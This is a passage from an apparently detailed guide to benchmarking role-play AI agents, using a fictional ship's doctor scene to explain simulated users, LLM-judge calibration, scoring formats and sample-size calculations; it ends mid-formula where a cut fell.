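Fixed dialogues make comparisons fair and are easy to rerun after a prompt change, but the agent has to continue from lines that someone else wrote for Pell. If the agent would have given in to the captain at once, a dialogue in which Pell has already refused twice hides that failure and shows the agent how to behave.

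Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, measured how much these inherited lines matter. They took five real role-play conversations and rewrote the character's earlier lines in two ways, one specific and responsive, the other generic and repetitive. The plot and the user's messages stayed the same. Four models then wrote the next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and an LLM judge scored the replies from 1 to 5:

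| Model | After good lines | After poor lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

Every model did worse after poor lines. To check whether the good lines themselves were raising the judge's scores, the researchers had it score the same replies with the two histories swapped. Identical replies scored 0.16 lower on average after the good lines than after the poor ones, so the models had written worse replies after the poor lines.

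The paper's headline figures are less reliable because the four models never continued the original conversation. The paper reports that, compared with that original, good lines raised scores by 0.21 and poor lines lowered them by 0.13. The baseline is a single shared set of 100 replies, so these figures mix the effect of the history with differences between the models and whatever wrote the baseline. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 0.26 above the baseline even after poor lines.

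The ranking also hardly changed. GPT-5.1 came first and DeepSeek last both times, and Claude and Gemini swapped places by a difference of a hundredth of a point. But GPT-5.1's lead over DeepSeek grew from 0.37 to 0.84. A fixed dialogue may therefore still identify the best model, but it poorly predicts how good a whole conversation with that model would be.

A simulated user avoids inherited lines but adds variation. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A developer who tested two agents with different simulators could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the agents.

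Some designs combine scripted and live turns. *RMTBench* uses user messages written in advance but keeps the agent's own replies in the conversation, so the agent's mistakes accumulate but the user can't react to them. *DynSess* (2026) supplies up to 50 turns of existing conversation and then lets the agent talk with a simulated user for 10 more. This tests the late part of a conversation without generating all the earlier turns, although the agent inherits lines that it didn't write.

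For most testers, fixed dialogues are best for narrow checks, such as whether Pell still recommends paracetamol after a change to his prompt. A decision to release an agent should be based mainly on free conversations, because users will have that kind.

### One simulated run, step by step

Suppose that one language model plays Captain Reeve in the fever scene and another plays Daniel Moss. A run then has seven steps:

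1. **Load the profile and scenario.** The agent receives Pell's profile, the setting and what he knows in the ninth week. It doesn't receive Reeve's private motives or the list of required behaviour, which is for the judge.
2. **Start the other participants.** Each one needs its own prompt and an empty history. Reeve's prompt contains his motives and what he should do if Pell refuses.
3. **Deliver the triggering event.** The software sends Reeve's opening line word for word, so that every agent faces the same demand. *RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, does this with its planned challenges but lets the simulated user paraphrase ordinary information.
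4. **Alternate turns.** With two speakers this is simple. With three, the software needs a rule for who speaks next, such as a fixed order.
5. **Update the state of the story.** After each round, a program or another model records the time, where everyone is and what each person has learned. If Pell sends Moss on deck, Moss can't answer questions in the sick bay. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes a common version of this mistake, in which two characters say goodbye, walk apart and go on chatting as before.
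6. **Stop.** The tester sets the stopping rule before the first run. This scene might end when Reeve leaves or after 20 turns, whichever comes first.
7. **Save everything.** The record should include every message and prompt, the state of the story after each round, any errors and the reason the run ended.

### Supporting characters and stopping rules in PersonaArena

*PersonaArena* automates most of this procedure. It used a language model to turn blog posts into 1,000 personas of ordinary people. Each evaluation samples 10 of them and puts them in everyday scenes, such as one where a dancer is nervous about cutting her long hair. The scenes are the same for every model.

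The model under test plays only the main character. Qwen3-32B plays the two or three supporting characters and acts as a controller. When a character speaks or acts, the controller picks whoever is most affected, prompts that character to react, and then updates each character's position and state of mind.

To see whether the supporting cast affects the result, the researchers replaced Qwen3-32B with GPT-4.1 in those roles. Scores rose slightly, but the ranking of the models and the pattern across scenes stayed much the same. In a separate experiment, changing only the controller to GPT-4.1 raised the scores of four tested models by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale and left their ranking unchanged. Qwen3-32B gained the most, so it doesn't seem to have benefited from having a copy of itself as the controller.

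This is encouraging for rankings, but scores from the two set-ups aren't interchangeable. Changing the controller widened Qwen3-32B's lead over Mistral-small-3.2 from 0.01 to 0.11. Both partners were capable models, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a weak one. The researchers say the choice of supporting model needs more study.

A *PersonaArena* scene can end early once the main character has shown enough of their background, personality, values, interests and experiences. Stopping early cut the running time by 34 to 57 per cent and lowered scores by only 0.05 to 0.12. But the agent's style then affects the length of its test. If Pell opens with "I've been a cautious man since I lost a boy to the knife", he reveals several of these things in one sentence. If he shows his caution through his actions instead, the scene runs longer and the agent has more chances to make a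 mistake. A turn limit or a plot event is a fairer stopping point for comparing agents.

### Simulators trained on real users in PALATE

Most simulated users are general-purpose models instructed to act like a person. For PALATE, the benchmark in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu and colleagues instead trained a separate simulator for each of five volunteers, who had each sent about 1,000 messages to a role-playing agent and rated its replies. Each simulator also learned when its volunteer tended to leave, and can end a conversation by producing a quit signal.

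In a test of the simulators, a judge saw a real message and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. An ordinary model with a prompt fooled it 18 per cent of the time, or 24 per cent with a written profile of the volunteer, while the trained simulators fooled it 56 per cent of the time. This is a large improvement, but the test covered single messages within real conversations, and a simulator could become less lifelike over a whole conversation of its own. All the volunteers had also talked to the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the simulators had no examples of how the volunteers would react to a very different model.

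PALATE has 300 character profiles, but its main test uses only 10, which the researchers chose before seeing any results. Each of the 16 agents played each character twice with each of the five simulators, for a total of 1,600 conversations. The rankings from the two repeats were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.96 or higher, but both repeats used the same characters and users.

The best agent depended on the user. Qwen3-Max came first for one volunteer and 13th for another, a difference that a developer using a single simulated user would have missed. Each volunteer also had personal scoring criteria, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the conversations and how much from the scoring. The volunteers have not tried all 16 agents themselves, so nobody knows whether they would agree with the rankings PALATE produced for them.

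### When a model plays both sides

MiniMax, which makes the companion app Talkie, built Role-Play Bench because testing new models on its users often took a week or more. The tested model plays both the character and the user for 100 turns, three times per scenario, and the judge scores only the character's lines.

A model playing both sides of a conversation may make it worse by playing the user badly. MiniMax reports statistically similar results when one fixed model played the user. But the company's own model, MiniMax-M2-her, had an advantage in the comparison because it can already suggest replies for users, which MiniMax says helps it imitate them. The other models had to rely on a prompt.

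MiniMax-M2-her ranked first on MiniMax's Role-Play Bench but 14th of 16 on PALATE. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were also in both tests, and all three ranked below it on Role-Play Bench and above it on PALATE. The rankings probably differ partly because Role-Play Bench measures errors, such as speaking on the user's behalf, while PALATE also rewards rich writing. PALATE's scores fit this explanation, since MiniMax-M2-her got 4.68 out of 5 for leaving users in control of their own actions but only 2.46 for varied expression.

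The system prompt may also have contributed. PALATE tells every agent that a reply normally has two to four paragraphs with detailed narration, but MiniMax had trained its model to be brief.

### What to hold constant and record

Every agent should get the same prompt in a comparison of models, but its own prompt and memory in a comparison of finished products. In both cases, the simulated users, the scenarios and the stopping rule should be the same for every agent, and the tester should record:

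- **Model version.** A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the record needs the exact version and the date. This applies to the simulated users and the controller as well as the agent.
- **System prompt.** The full text matters, including rules about length, format and safety.
- **Memory.** Unless the test is about memory, each run should start with none. Otherwise Pell may remember arguing with the captain in the previous run. If the product depends on memory, every run should load the same saved copy.
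- **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature, the maximum length of a reply and the amount of extended reasoning.
- **Context limit.** This is the most text that the model can take in at once. When a conversation exceeds it, the software has to cut or summarise something. If it cuts Pell's profile at turn 60, the result looks like a character fading, but the model no longer has the character to play.
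- **Refusals.** The tester should save refusals and count them, not run the scene again until the agent complies.

Suppose an agent refuses to play 4 of 20 scenes and averages 80 in the other 16. Reporting only the 80 would reward it for avoiding scenes, perhaps the hardest ones. Counting each refusal as zero lowers the average to 64, but that treats a justified refusal as the worst possible performance. The clearest report gives the average of 80 for the 16 completed scenes, the number of refusals, and the reason for each.

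The tester can repeat a run if the connection is lost or if the model playing Reeve refuses to threaten Pell. A run with such a refusal hasn't tested the agent. Before testing begins, the tester should write down the grounds for repeating a run, and then apply them to every agent.

### Faults of simulated users

The best evidence about simulated users comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks.

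Differences in the transcripts may explain this. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. Just 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. A person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", whereas a simulator would give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When the agent got something wrong, people complained, but simulators often politely tried another approach.

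Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended social conversation, and nobody should expect the same percentages in role-play. But similar faults would be easy to spot in the fever scene:

| Fault | In the transcript | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Too cooperative | Reeve says, "You're quite right, Doctor. The boy stays below." | Pell never has to resist pressure. |
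| Too articulate | Reeve says, "I understand your concern, but I must balance his health against our safety." | Pell never faces a blunt or confused order. |
| Tells everything at once | Reeve's first speech includes the order, his reasons and his fear of the owners. | Pell has nothing to find out. |
| Leaks the answer | Reeve says, "Surely a cautious man like you won't send up a sick boy?" | The agent can take Pell's caution from the captain's words. |
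| Invents facts | Reeve says, "Without him at the pumps we'll sink." | Pell may now give way without fault. |
| Accepts mistakes | Reeve says, "Good, give him the paracetamol." | The agent's error goes unchallenged and may spread. |
| Swaps roles | Reeve takes Moss's pulse and recommends rest. | The captain does the doctor's job. |
| Won't leave | Reeve and Pell thank each other for six turns. | Empty turns dilute the score. |

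Leaks and inventions do the most harm, because they can change what counts as a good reply. To guard against leaks, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives its simulated user the answer to a maths problem, so that it can recognise a correct solution, but forbids it to reveal or hint at the answer. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) instead withholds from the simulator the preferences that the agent has to work out. Withholding the information is safer whenever the simulator can do without it. Reeve knows that he hid a case of typhus, but the fever scene does not depend on this, so the tester should leave it out of Reeve's prompt.

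The tester can also have another model check the transcripts for leaks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a judge listed the hidden details in each of the simulator's answers and noted whether the agent had asked for them. The agent had not asked for only 1 to 3 per cent of the details the simulator gave. But 20 to 31 per cent of the simulator's answers contained two or more details, although it was instructed to give one at a time. The checklist in *ARGUS* (2026) covers other faults, including invented facts, mixed-up details and agreement with things the agent made up. It also marks a simulator down for withholding information the agent asked for, which matters because a simulator with too many restrictions can become useless.

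Tighter instructions reduce simulator errors. *MultiVerse* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that had simulator errors in 40 to 47 per cent of conversations in its older areas, but in 16 per cent in a new area that restricted the simulated user's behaviour.

Making a simulator more lifelike is hard. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Lower agent scores don't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which simulators trained on real users' messages lowered assistants' performance, and takes this as a sign that the simulators expose hidden weaknesses. But when Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, the agent did worse with all of them than with people, which they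 attributed to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

Some groups of users are also harder to imitate than others. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Testing with simulated users also overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so a tester can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

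It therefore makes sense to test the simulator before any agents. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated the realism of six candidate simulators across ten scenarios without knowing which model was which, and the researchers then used one simulator for every model they tested. Zhou and colleagues also recommend having people repeat a small set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents keep their ranking. For Pell, a few people could play the captain in ten of the scenes with each of the leading agents. If the ranking changes, the developer should trust the simulated captain less and pay for more conversations with people.

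## Scoring the transcripts

A tester who runs 10 agents through 60 scenes has at least 600 transcripts, too many for most teams to read. An LLM judge can score them all, but the judge is another source of variation in the scores. It can make an agent look worse in some scenes when the agent's performance hasn't dropped, or hide a real drop. These errors are more likely with some scoring formats than with others.

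### Four scoring formats

| Format | Judge's answer | Good for | Risk when comparing scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable items | Yes, no or not tested | Knowledge, required and forbidden behaviour | Some scenes test fewer or easier items |
| Graded criteria | A rating, such as 1 to 5 | Voice, emotion, pacing | The judge may be stricter in some genres |
| Pairwise choice | A, B or a tie | Choosing between similar agents | A scene that defeats both agents looks normal |
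| Reward model | One number per reply | Ranking many replies cheaply | The numbers may not mean the same thing in every scene |

A pairwise choice shows which agent is better, but not whether either is good. If two agents both perform badly in German, each may still win half of its German comparisons.

A reward model learns from people's choices between replies, and gives each reply a score, *r*. The usual training formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer reply A:

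*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A score difference of 1 means a 73 per cent probability that the higher-scoring reply is preferred, and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent. Both replies in a training pair normally answer the same message, so adding 5 to every score in the fever scene would leave all the predictions unchanged. The training therefore doesn't make a 3 in the fever scene equal to a 3 in the deathbed scene. A tester can use the scores to rank replies within a scene, but the raw averages don't reliably show which scenes are hardest.

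### One exchange scored in two ways

Suppose Captain Reeve gives his order in the fever scene and agent A's Pell replies, "No, sir. He's kept no water down since morning, and after that typhus in steerage I'll take no chances with a fever." Agent B's Pell replies, "No, Captain. Daniel Moss has a fever. He must remain in the sick bay. I will examine him again later."

The first four rows below come from the scenario record. The last is an invented rating from a judge asked how well the reply portrays Pell.

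| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps Moss below | Yes | Yes |
| Stays respectful | Yes | Yes |
| Uses no medicine from after 1853 | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't mention the typhus case | No | Yes |
| Items passed | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Portrayal, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 |

Agent B ranks first on the checklist, but Agent A ranks first on the rating. Agent A shows knowledge of the typhus in the ninth week, before Pell could know about it. A judge could easily miss this error without a specific question, because it sounds like the caution expected of Pell. Agent B makes no mistakes but sounds stiff and impersonal, which no checklist item covers. The developer needs both results to see A's problem with knowledge and B's problem with voice.

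### Items that never come up

*TRACE Bench* (2026), from Kuaishou's GameMind Lab, turns each character profile into a fixed checklist averaging about 27 items. A language model plays the user, steers the conversation towards items that haven't come up, and marks each item as completed, failed or untestable, citing the lines that justify the mark. A single violation fails an item for the whole run.

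Seven people checked 600 of these marks, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 93 per cent of cases. But a judge that passed every item would have matched them about 85 per cent of the time, because the agents passed about that share of the items. Corrected for chance, the model's agreement with people is probably about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.73 among the people themselves.

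The lab also applied its checklists to 95 published conversations from MiniMax's Role-Play Bench. Each had 102 messages, yet together they covered only 74 per cent of the items. In one case, the judge's average score was 99.5 although only five of the character's nine items had come up. When the steering user talked to the same model, the conversations covered 99.9 per cent of the items in at most 65 messages. The model passed 97 per cent of the items that came up in the published conversations, but only 83 per cent with the steering user.

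A judge therefore needs "not tested" as a possible answer, and the tester should report how many items each scene covered. Otherwise a scene that gives Pell no chance to fail will look like one he handles well. Scores also depend on how hard the user presses the character. When the lab gave its simulated user questions based on earlier failures, character-consistency scores fell for all 26 models, by 8.5 points on average, although the checklists hadn't changed.

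The judge also has to be told which lines the agent wrote. In an early version of *TRACE Bench*, every conversation began with fixed lines from the testers. Nineteen per cent of the items the model settled in the first round were based entirely on opening lines the testers had written for the character.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

A single rating for a whole reply can hide opposite mistakes. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, had GPT-4o rate each sentence of a reply from 1 to 5 on a personality trait. They then calculated three measures:

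- **Accuracy** is the share of sentences in the intended range.
- **Internal consistency** is 1 − 2*s*/(max − min), where *s* is the standard deviation of the sentence ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, this is 1 − *s*/2.
- **Retest consistency** compares the spread of ratings across repeated replies to the same prompt.

Suppose a character should be neither introverted nor extraverted, so the target is 3. One reply has sentences rated 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another has 5, 1, 5 and 1. Both average 3, but the first scores 1 on both accuracy and internal consistency, and the second scores 0 on both.

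Sentence scores also differed between tasks. When GPT-4o played personas low in a trait, such as a careless or disagreeable person, 82 per cent of its sentences were on target in interviews but only 43 per cent in social media posts. To check the ratings, six people compared 250 pairs of sentences that GPT-4o had rated differently. The rank correlations between their judgements and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the trait.

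Shin and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence on its own may lose the context of the reply, and they left out sentences that showed no sign of the trait. A steady score also isn't always the right one for Pell. If he is confiding in a frightened patient when the hostile mate walks in, he should go quiet. His openness ratings would then vary widely and his internal consistency would be low, although he had behaved as specified. The tester should compare each sentence with what the specification requires at that moment, and use the sentence scores to find lines worth reading.

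### Why four results need separate scores

Fidelity, factual accuracy, safety and enjoyment can vary independently. Agent A's reply is enjoyable and mostly faithful, but it contains a factual error. If the judge gives one overall score, the reply's charm can offset the error, and in another scene charm could offset a missed emergency.

Factual errors should be judged against the character's profile, the period and the story so far. Pell may say that bad air spreads fever, because many doctors believed it in 1853. A judge that checks him against modern medicine would wrongly count this as an error, though it would be an error for him to talk about bacteria. The tester should also report the length of the replies with the number of errors, since a talkative character has more chances to make one.

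Combining several measures into one score can hide where models differ. In *TRACE Bench*, MiniMax's M2-her and Ministral-3-14B both scored 87.8 for consistency with the character, but their overall scores were 91.0 and 78.6. The overall score also includes language quality, repetition and length, and Ministral did much worse on language and length. A developer who saw only the overall scores might wrongly conclude that Ministral was worse at keeping to a character.

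Enjoyment is the hardest of the four to automate. The lab says charm, pacing and immersion are hard to capture in a checklist. An LLM judge can only predict whether people would enjoy a conversation, so this score needs the most checking against real users.

### How often judges agree with people

*RP-Bench*, a 2026 community leaderboard separate from MiniMax's, reports that LLM judges disagree with people. Users compared pairs of single replies, and the site kept 1,857 votes after removing suspect ones. It reports that the resulting ranking had correlations of −0.31 to −0.07 with every judging method, but its table also includes weaker correlations of −0.02 and −0.03.

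These figures are weak evidence that the judges are wrong. Only 11 models have both kinds of score, so although the measured correlation for the judge's overall rating is −0.14, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The judge also rated whole conversations, while the voters saw one reply at a time. When 116 voters compared complete 12-turn conversations, the correlation with the judge was 0.495 across 20 models, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation between the two human rankings was −0.13, so people may value different things in a single reply and in a long conversation.

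The voters chose to take part, and the site warns that its results reflect their tastes. The benchmark was calibrated on the votes and on only about 12 chats from about five role-players.

The site's result on answer order is more worrying. The site ran 168 pairwise comparisons twice, swapping the two answers the second time, and the judge changed its choice of winner in 64 per cent of them. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50 per cent, so this one was often choosing by position rather than content.

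Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, tested judges on pairs of role-play dialogues that differ only in the last reply. Three annotators had decided which reply was better. The table shows how often a judge agreed, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Judge | Average of seven criteria | Narrative | Following instructions | Safety | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
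| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 78.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 69.4% | 82.0% | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| InternLM2-20B reward model | 70.6% | 70.4% | 76.0% | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| RoleRM | 88.3% | 90.7% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 88.2% |

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at judging whether a character followed instructions, but much worse at judging safety. The percentages imply that each criterion had only 50 to 71 pairs, so a gap of a few points means little. GPT-5's 22-point gap between its best and worst criteria is harder to attribute to chance.

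Ding and colleagues trained RoleRM themselves, on role-play data that people had ranked by similar criteria. The training and test samples were separate but came partly from the same datasets, so RoleRM's lead may shrink on another team's transcripts. The test may also be easier than real use, because the filters kept only pairs with a clear winner, 172 of a sample of 1,000 candidates. The general chat models also had an advantage, because the researchers tried two ways of prompting each one and reported the better result.

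Judging is harder when neither reply contains an obvious mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 LLM judges on pairs of correct creative texts of similar length, and they agreed with people only 53.9 per cent of the time on average. The best reward model agreed with people 81.8 per cent of the time in English. Role-play was its worst genre in English, at 65.5 per cent, but one of its best in Chinese, at 84.6 per cent. These role-play percentages appear to come from only about 29 English and 13 Chinese pairs, so much of the difference could be chance. The results table also probably contains a copying error, because two different reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

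A model acting as a judge may not recognise which character is speaking. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models two turns of dialogue, named the first speaker, and asked them to pick the second from several people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8 per cent of the time. Twenty people averaged 90.8 per cent on 50 of the items that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong.

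The gap is real but hard to measure from these figures. The researchers kept only items that another model, Qwen-max, got wrong or was unsure about, so the models would do better on ordinary dialogue. Some items are also faulty. One lists Huck Finn and Huckleberry Finn as separate candidates, and another marks Tywin Lannister as correct although the speaker is Tyrion according to the paper's own analysis. Most role-play tests also name every speaker in the transcript. The result still casts doubt on how well models judge voice, because a judge that can't tell Ron Weasley's lines from Hermione's is unlikely to be reliable on whether an agent sounds like Ron.

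Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer barely helped in *PersonaEval*. Showing the judge a few worked examples helped more, and models trained to reason before answering did best.

Other studies report much better agreement. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the majority of three people in 90 to 100 per cent of comparisons on criteria for characters. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated with two annotators' scores at 0.82 and 0.84, while the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. This may be because newer judges are better. But agreement also depends on how much the agents differ. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* found that automatic rankings became much worse when the models were close in quality. One of the comparisons in *EvolvingWorld* was between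 a small model and a version trained for the task. Two good versions of Pell would be harder to tell apart, so a developer choosing between them should expect lower agreement.

### A judge that is harsher in some scenes

A judge can be accurate on average and still be wrong about every type of scene. Suppose an agent plays Pell equally well in three types of scene, and people and two judges give these invented scores:

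| Type of scene | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | 70 | 76 | 71 |
| Deathbeds | 70 | 75 | 69 |
| Comic scenes | 70 | 59 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Judge 1 might score comic exaggeration as a break in character. A developer who saw only those scores would conclude that the agent is unreliable and spend weeks rewriting Pell's jokes. Similarly, an 8-point drop when Pell switches to German might come entirely from a judge that scores German transcripts more strictly.

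A judge model's scores can also hide a real difference. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of office agents, compared scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge, with scores from people on 24 text samples and 24 visual ones. People scored the visual work much higher on average (0.666, against 0.476 for text), while Claude scored the two about the same (0.492 for visual work and 0.504 for text).

The type of text can change which judge is more accurate. In *PersonaEval*, GPT-4.1 identified 60 per cent of speakers from English novels and GPT-4o identified 41 per cent. On transcripts of experts explaining a subject, where the judge had to work out the listener's level, from child to expert, GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent and GPT-4o scored 57 per cent. Both did worse on Chinese scripts than on English novels, but those texts differ in both language and type.

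If a judge marks every agent down by the same amount in comic scenes, the effect is the same as if the scenes were harder, and the agents' ranking doesn't change. If it marks down one agent's style of comedy in particular, the ranking can change. Writing more comic scenes won't fix this, because the judge will make the same mistake in each one.

Running the judge again won't expose the problem either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined customer service tasks and found that a judge's repeat verdicts matched each other 98.2 per cent of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time.

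### Calibrating the judge

Calibration means comparing the judge with people before trusting its scores. The tester should do it separately for each type of scene:

1. **Sample every type.** Choose about 20 transcripts at random from each genre and language, and include every agent and both short and long conversations. Length matters because the judges in *Stable Personas* agreed less as conversations grew. A random sample of the whole corpus might contain only two comic scenes.
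2. **Have people rate them.** At least two people who speak the language well should rate each transcript independently. They should use the judge's criteria, without seeing the judge's scores or the name of the agent.
3. **Use two judges from different developers.** If possible, neither developer should have made an agent in the test. One judge can mislead even about the direction of a change, as happened with *ArcANE*'s trajectory score, and NCP-Bench's count of clean runs also depended on the auditor.
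4. **Swap the order.** Run every pairwise comparison both ways. If the winner changes, count a tie, as Ding and colleagues did, and report how often this happens.
5. **Report agreement for each type.** Give the average difference between the judge and people, which shows whether the judge is harsh, and the rank correlation, which shows whether it puts the transcripts in the right order. For yes-or-no items, correct the agreement for chance.
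6. **Fix the judge and check it on new transcripts.** Clearer criteria or a few scored examples may be enough. Then keep the judge's version and prompt the same for the whole test.

Agreement among the human raters also belongs in the report, because *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats it as the practical ceiling for a judge on subjective criteria. One overall figure isn't enough, because the judge's correlation with human raters in that study varied widely by task: it was 0.575 for image generation but only 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms.

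The choice of measure can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *From Facts to Insights* reports agreement of more than 99 per cent between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this figure measures how close their scores were on average. Two judges that gave nearly every reply a 4 would also reach that figure, even if they disagreed about which replies were best.

Twenty transcripts are enough to find a large bias. If the differences between the judge's scores and people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The tester would almost certainly notice that Judge 1 scores comic scenes 11 points too harshly, but could easily miss a bias of 3 points.

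If the judge still scores one type of scene too low after these changes, the tester can add the average shortfall to those scores, provided the shortfall is similar for every agent. If it varies between agents, people should score those scenes themselves.

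## Choosing the sample size and reporting the result

A well-calibrated judge can't make up for too few scenarios. The tester has to decide how many scenarios to use, and how often to run each one, before the main test begins, because stopping as soon as one agent takes the lead would favour whichever agent was lucky early on. A pilot test provides the data for this decision.

### From a pilot to the full test

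Suppose a pilot runs six models twice in each of 12 scenes, for a total of 144 conversations. The tester can then estimate the three variances in the generalizability coefficient:

1. **Residual.** For each model in each scene, square the difference between the two runs and halve it. The average of these values is *V*(residual), say 36.
2. **Model-by-scenario interaction.** Average the two runs, subtract the model's average and the scene's average, and add back the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by (6 − 1) × (12 − 1) = 55. If this gives 82, subtract half the residual variance, because each value is an average of two runs: 82 − 18 = 64.
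3. **Model.** Calculate the variance of the six models' averages, say 22.8, and subtract what the other two sources contribute: 22.8 − 64/12 − 36/24 = 16.

These match the invented variances from earlier. Rearranging the coefficient gives the number of scenarios needed for a target *G*:

scenarios ≥ [*G* / (1 − *G*)] × [*V*(model × scenario) + *V*(residual) / runs] / *V*(model)

For a coefficient of 0.90, the first factor is 9, and the results are:

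| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 47 | 94 |
| 3 | 43 | 129 |
| 5 | 41 | 205 |
| Unlimited | 36 | – |

Aiming for a lower coefficient can save a lot of money. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of running their nine agent benchmarks in full at more than $47,000. They projected that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144.

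The least certain value in this calculation is *V*(model), because six models give only a rough estimate of how much models differ. With the pilot above, a 95 per cent confidence interval for *V*(model) would run from about 2 to 130. The number of scenarios needed, with one run each, could therefore be anywhere from 7 to more than 400.

A tester who wants to compare two particular agents can avoid this problem by choosing the smallest difference worth detecting, *δ*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this. With the variances above, it becomes:

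scenarios = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × [*V*(model × scenario) + *V*(residual) / runs] / *δ*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 63 scenarios with one run each, or 48 with three runs each. Detecting a 3-point difference takes 175 scenarios with one run each, and a developer may decide that a difference that small doesn't justify the extra scenarios.

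### When repeated runs are worth buying

In the table above, going from one run to three saves 14 scenarios but adds 72 conversations per model. Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of a new scenario. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of runs for measuring one model's score. For ranking models, the equivalent formula is:

runs = √{[*V*(residual) / *V*(model × scenario)] × (cost of a scenario / cost of a run)}

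The cost of a run covers one conversation with every agent in the test, plus the scoring. If writing and reviewing a scenario costs as much as 16 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is √(36/64 × 16) = 3. If a scenario costs no more than a run, the formula gives at most 0.75, so the tester should run each scenario once and write more of them.

Repeats can improve precision only up to a point. In Miller's example, which assumes pass-or-fail questions with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain, unlimited repeats would remove two-thirds of the variance in a model's score. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by giving 16 models 99 coding problems, five times with each of two prompts. For the median model, unlimited repeats would remove only about a quarter of the variance and narrow the confidence interval by 14 per cent. The most the interval could narrow for any model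 was 23 per cent. About 80 per cent of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, which left little variation for repeats to average out.

Role-play may benefit more from repeats than the problems Zhou and colleagues used. Those problems had checkable solutions, and the temperature was 0.3, which keeps a model's answers similar. In *EVA-Bench*'s airline calls, the residual variance for task completion was five times the interaction variance, so the formula would give more repeats than it does for Pell.

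Lowering the temperature is a poor way to make runs agree. Miller points out that it changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

### Confidence intervals based on scenarios

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true score. To calculate one, the tester must decide what counts as an independent observation. Suppose a judge checks 15 of Pell's replies in each of 20 scenes and finds 80 per cent of the 300 in character. If the replies were independent, the interval would be 80 ± 4.5 per cent. But if Pell gives in to the captain at turn 3, he will probably still be too obliging at turn 9. The tester should therefore score each scene and calculate the interval from the variation between those scores. If the 20 scene scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error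 is 20/√20 = 4.5 points, and the interval is 80 ± 9.4 per cent, about twice as wide.

When scenes contribute different numbers of replies, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related scores as one draw. With *n* scores in total and an overall average of *s̄*, the formula amounts to:

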